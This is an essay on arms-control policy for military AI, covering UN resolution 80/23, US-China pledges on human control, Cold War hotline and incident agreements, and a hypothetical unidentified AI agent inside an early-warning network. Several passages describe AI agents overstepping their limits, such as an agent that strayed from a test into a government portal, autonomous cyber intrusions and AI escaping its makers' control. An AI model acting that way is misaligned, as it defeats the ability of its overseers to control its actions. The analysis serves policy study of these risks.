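On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, since there was no public sign that either country planned to let a machine make that decision. The statement did not cover who may decide to attack the other country's command systems, or whether AI may be used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

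France and Britain have promised more broadly to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" matters because a president who must decide within minutes depends on the warning he receives, so a machine that produced the warning could influence his decision even if he made it himself.

The UN General Assembly quoted both promises in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution, which isn't legally binding, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. Its preamble lists intrusion among the weaknesses of AI systems,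 but the resolution has no provision against states intruding into each other's command networks.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The text quotes promises made by four governments, three of which voted against it while the fourth abstained.

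RSIS reports that the American, British and French governments thought the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems, and that China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. None of the five gave opposition to human control itself as a reason. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, links the American vote to a wider dislike of international controls on AI. Both explanations could be true. The votes suggest that nuclear-armed states will promise human control in their own words but do not want other countries to set the standard.

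The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals, made in September 2026, to extend human control to cyberattacks. Both come from scholars in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

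These rules would leave a large gap, because a general who ordered an AI agent into a Chinese warning network would meet Sisson's condition. The rule on autonomous attacks would prevent an agent from starting one without orders. That is worth doing because the victim could not easily tell such an attack from a deliberate one. But the rule could also make any intrusion look worse, since the victim would have more reason to think a person had ordered it. A ban on targeting warning networks would cover both ordered and autonomous attacks. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

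### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second wording would allow a great deal of autonomy in operations that a government considered minor.

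China's account differs from Bessent's. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The newspaper presents this as Xi's own view, whereas Bessent described something both leaders had accepted. Xi's statement covers all AI, including civilian systems that might escape their makers' control, but the report does not mention military decisions or say what an army must do.

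VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (superintelligence) reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The two leaders may well have agreed on what Bessent described, and China has had no obvious reason to contradict him. But an official who later accused the other country of breaking the promise would have no agreed text to quote, whereas the 2024 statement provides one.

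The understanding also probably does not cover the cyber operations that matter most here. An intelligence service that puts an agent in a warning network to copy files could say that it has not launched a military operation, let alone a major one.

### What counts as human control

Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise they could use the term for very different amounts of autonomy. One army might require a person to approve every target. Another might let an officer approve a general goal and leave the agent to find the targets, or require only that somebody be able to switch the agent off.

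A vague phrase like "human control" does less harm when it applies to launching nuclear weapons, because a launch is a single, rare decision and it is fairly clear what it would mean for a president to make it. A cyber operation can involve thousands of small choices in a few minutes, and no person can judge each one. A workable rule might require that a named officer approve a list of networks in advance and that the agent be unable to operate outside them. Operations could still be quick, but the officer would be responsible for the list.

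Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless leaders define which decisions must stay with people. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy most definitions of human control, so the rule would also have to give officers enough time and information to refuse.

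### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a hotline for written messages, which are less likely to be mistranslated than a telephone call. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship. The United States used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet leaders could have thought the United States was entering the war.

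A less famous agreement is more directly useful for cyber incidents. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The promise applies regardless of who caused the interference or what technology they used, so it would cover interference by an AI agent as well as radar jamming. China is not a party to the agreement.

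The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for routine encounters between the Soviet and American navies. In the 1960s their ships had followed each other closely and sometimes collided, and aircraft had flown low over the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on the other side's ships. The navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and meet every year to review them, but neither had to reveal what its ships could do.

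Dangerous encounters became less frequent but did not stop. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off the Soviet coast in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through those waters. The agreement worked best where both navies wanted to avoid an accident and needed to agree on how. Captains could also see when a ship came too close, which helped.

The United States and China already have a similar arrangement at sea. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for air and sea encounters. An arrangement for computer networks could set up regular talks about recent intrusions, but the officers would find it much harder to agree on what had happened. Two navies can compare photographs of a near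 collision, but an agency that discusses an intrusion may reveal its detection methods.

### The AI incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, and they also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or specifies who should answer a call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

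Bessent described the channel more narrowly in November, when he said the two countries were still establishing it. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text of his speech, each country would use it to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Such notifications would help if an American company lost control of an agent and the government knew about it, but they would help less if a country found an agent in its network and wanted to know whose it was.

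The choice of officials also matters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, and the Treasury Secretary has done most of the public explaining on the American side. Trade officials can discuss how to test models, but they do not run missile-warning systems. A separate military agreement might fill this gap. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

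Trump and Xi did little in public at Shenzhen to settle these questions. They and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point joint declaration on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). In it, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI or cyber operations.

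*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a 1985 joint statement with the Soviet Union. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that the leaders set no date for the new dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The dialogue is still a reasonable place to discuss intrusions into warning systems, since the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals would all take part.

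### When nobody answers

The United States and China already have hotlines for military crises, but China has not always used them. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A new hotline for AI would have the same problem if the person who answered it was not authorized to say anything.

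This is a serious objection to relying on a hotline during a fast crisis, but a weaker objection to having one, because a line costs little and a government that wants to prevent a war will need it. The two countries could also agree in advance on a few messages that a duty officer may send without approval, such as confirming that he has received the warning or saying that his government is investigating. Such a reply would not establish who was responsible, but the caller would at least know that the other side was paying attention.

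### An unknown agent in an early-warning network

Suppose during a dispute over Taiwan, American technicians find an AI agent in a network that carries data from missile-warning radars. It has copied files but changed nothing. It is built on a Chinese open-weight model, so it might belong to China's armed forces, to Russia or to criminals. It might also have strayed from a company's test, as OpenAI's agent did when it entered the Australian government portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack.

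The technicians would first isolate the network and compare its warnings with those from satellites, whatever the two governments had agreed. But isolating it could leave the United States with less warning during a tense week.

If the two countries had agreed to put warning networks off limits, the United States could complain about the agent's presence without proving that it was meant to do damage. A Chinese agency would also have had a reason to keep out. But the ban would make the agent more frightening if it did turn out to be Chinese. Suppose that without a ban, a rival makes 100 such intrusions, 95 to spy and five to prepare an attack. If a ban stops 80 percent of the spying and none of the preparation, 24 intrusions remain. The number of spying intrusions that could cause a false alarm falls from 95 to 19, but the share of intrusions that are preparations for attack rises from 5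 percent to about 21 percent.

Under a pledge of human control, the United States could ask whether any Chinese official had approved the operation. If every operation needed a named officer's approval, China could quickly check its records and say that nobody had ordered this one, or that an agent had gone beyond its approved targets. The United States could not confirm the answer, but a prompt and specific answer would be more reassuring than a general denial.

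A working channel would let the United States ask China to stop the agent without China having to reveal any code. If China agreed and the agent shut down at the arranged time, the United States would have good evidence that China could control it. China might hesitate, because stopping the agent would amount to admitting that it was Chinese. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand not to treat help with stopping an agent as an admission of an attack. If the agent belonged to somebody else, China could say so and perhaps help to trace it.

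The United States and China have only parts of this. They have an unwritten understanding about military decisions and an agreement to create a channel, which Bessent described as a way for each country to report incidents with its own models. It is unclear whether the channel would cover an agent with no known owner, built on a model that anyone can download. The 1971 agreement covers interference with warning systems, but it applies only between the United States and Russia. Asking China to accept the same duty would address this gap more directly than another general statement about AI.

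### Promises about secret operations

These agreements cannot be verified, so an intelligence agency that expects to stay hidden could enter a warning network, deny it and carry on. The history of the Obama–Xi agreement on commercial hacking also suggests that a government may keep its promise only while doing so suits it.

However, a state loses less if its rival breaks this kind of promise than if its rival breaks a disarmament treaty. A country that destroys its exploits while its rival keeps them has weakened itself, but one that stays out of its rival's warning network keeps all its weapons and can still defend its own network. The rival might break in, but it might have done so without an agreement too. The honest country gives up intelligence and a chance to disable its rival's warnings, which it could hardly do without risking nuclear war.

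A government could also enforce its promise on its own agencies. It could tell its cyber command that no agent may enter a foreign missile-warning network, build that limit into its agents, and require the head of government to approve any exception. It would know whether its agencies had obeyed, even if its rival did not know. Any nuclear-armed state could issue such an order without waiting for the others, and doing so would reduce the danger that its own agent would start a war by mistake.
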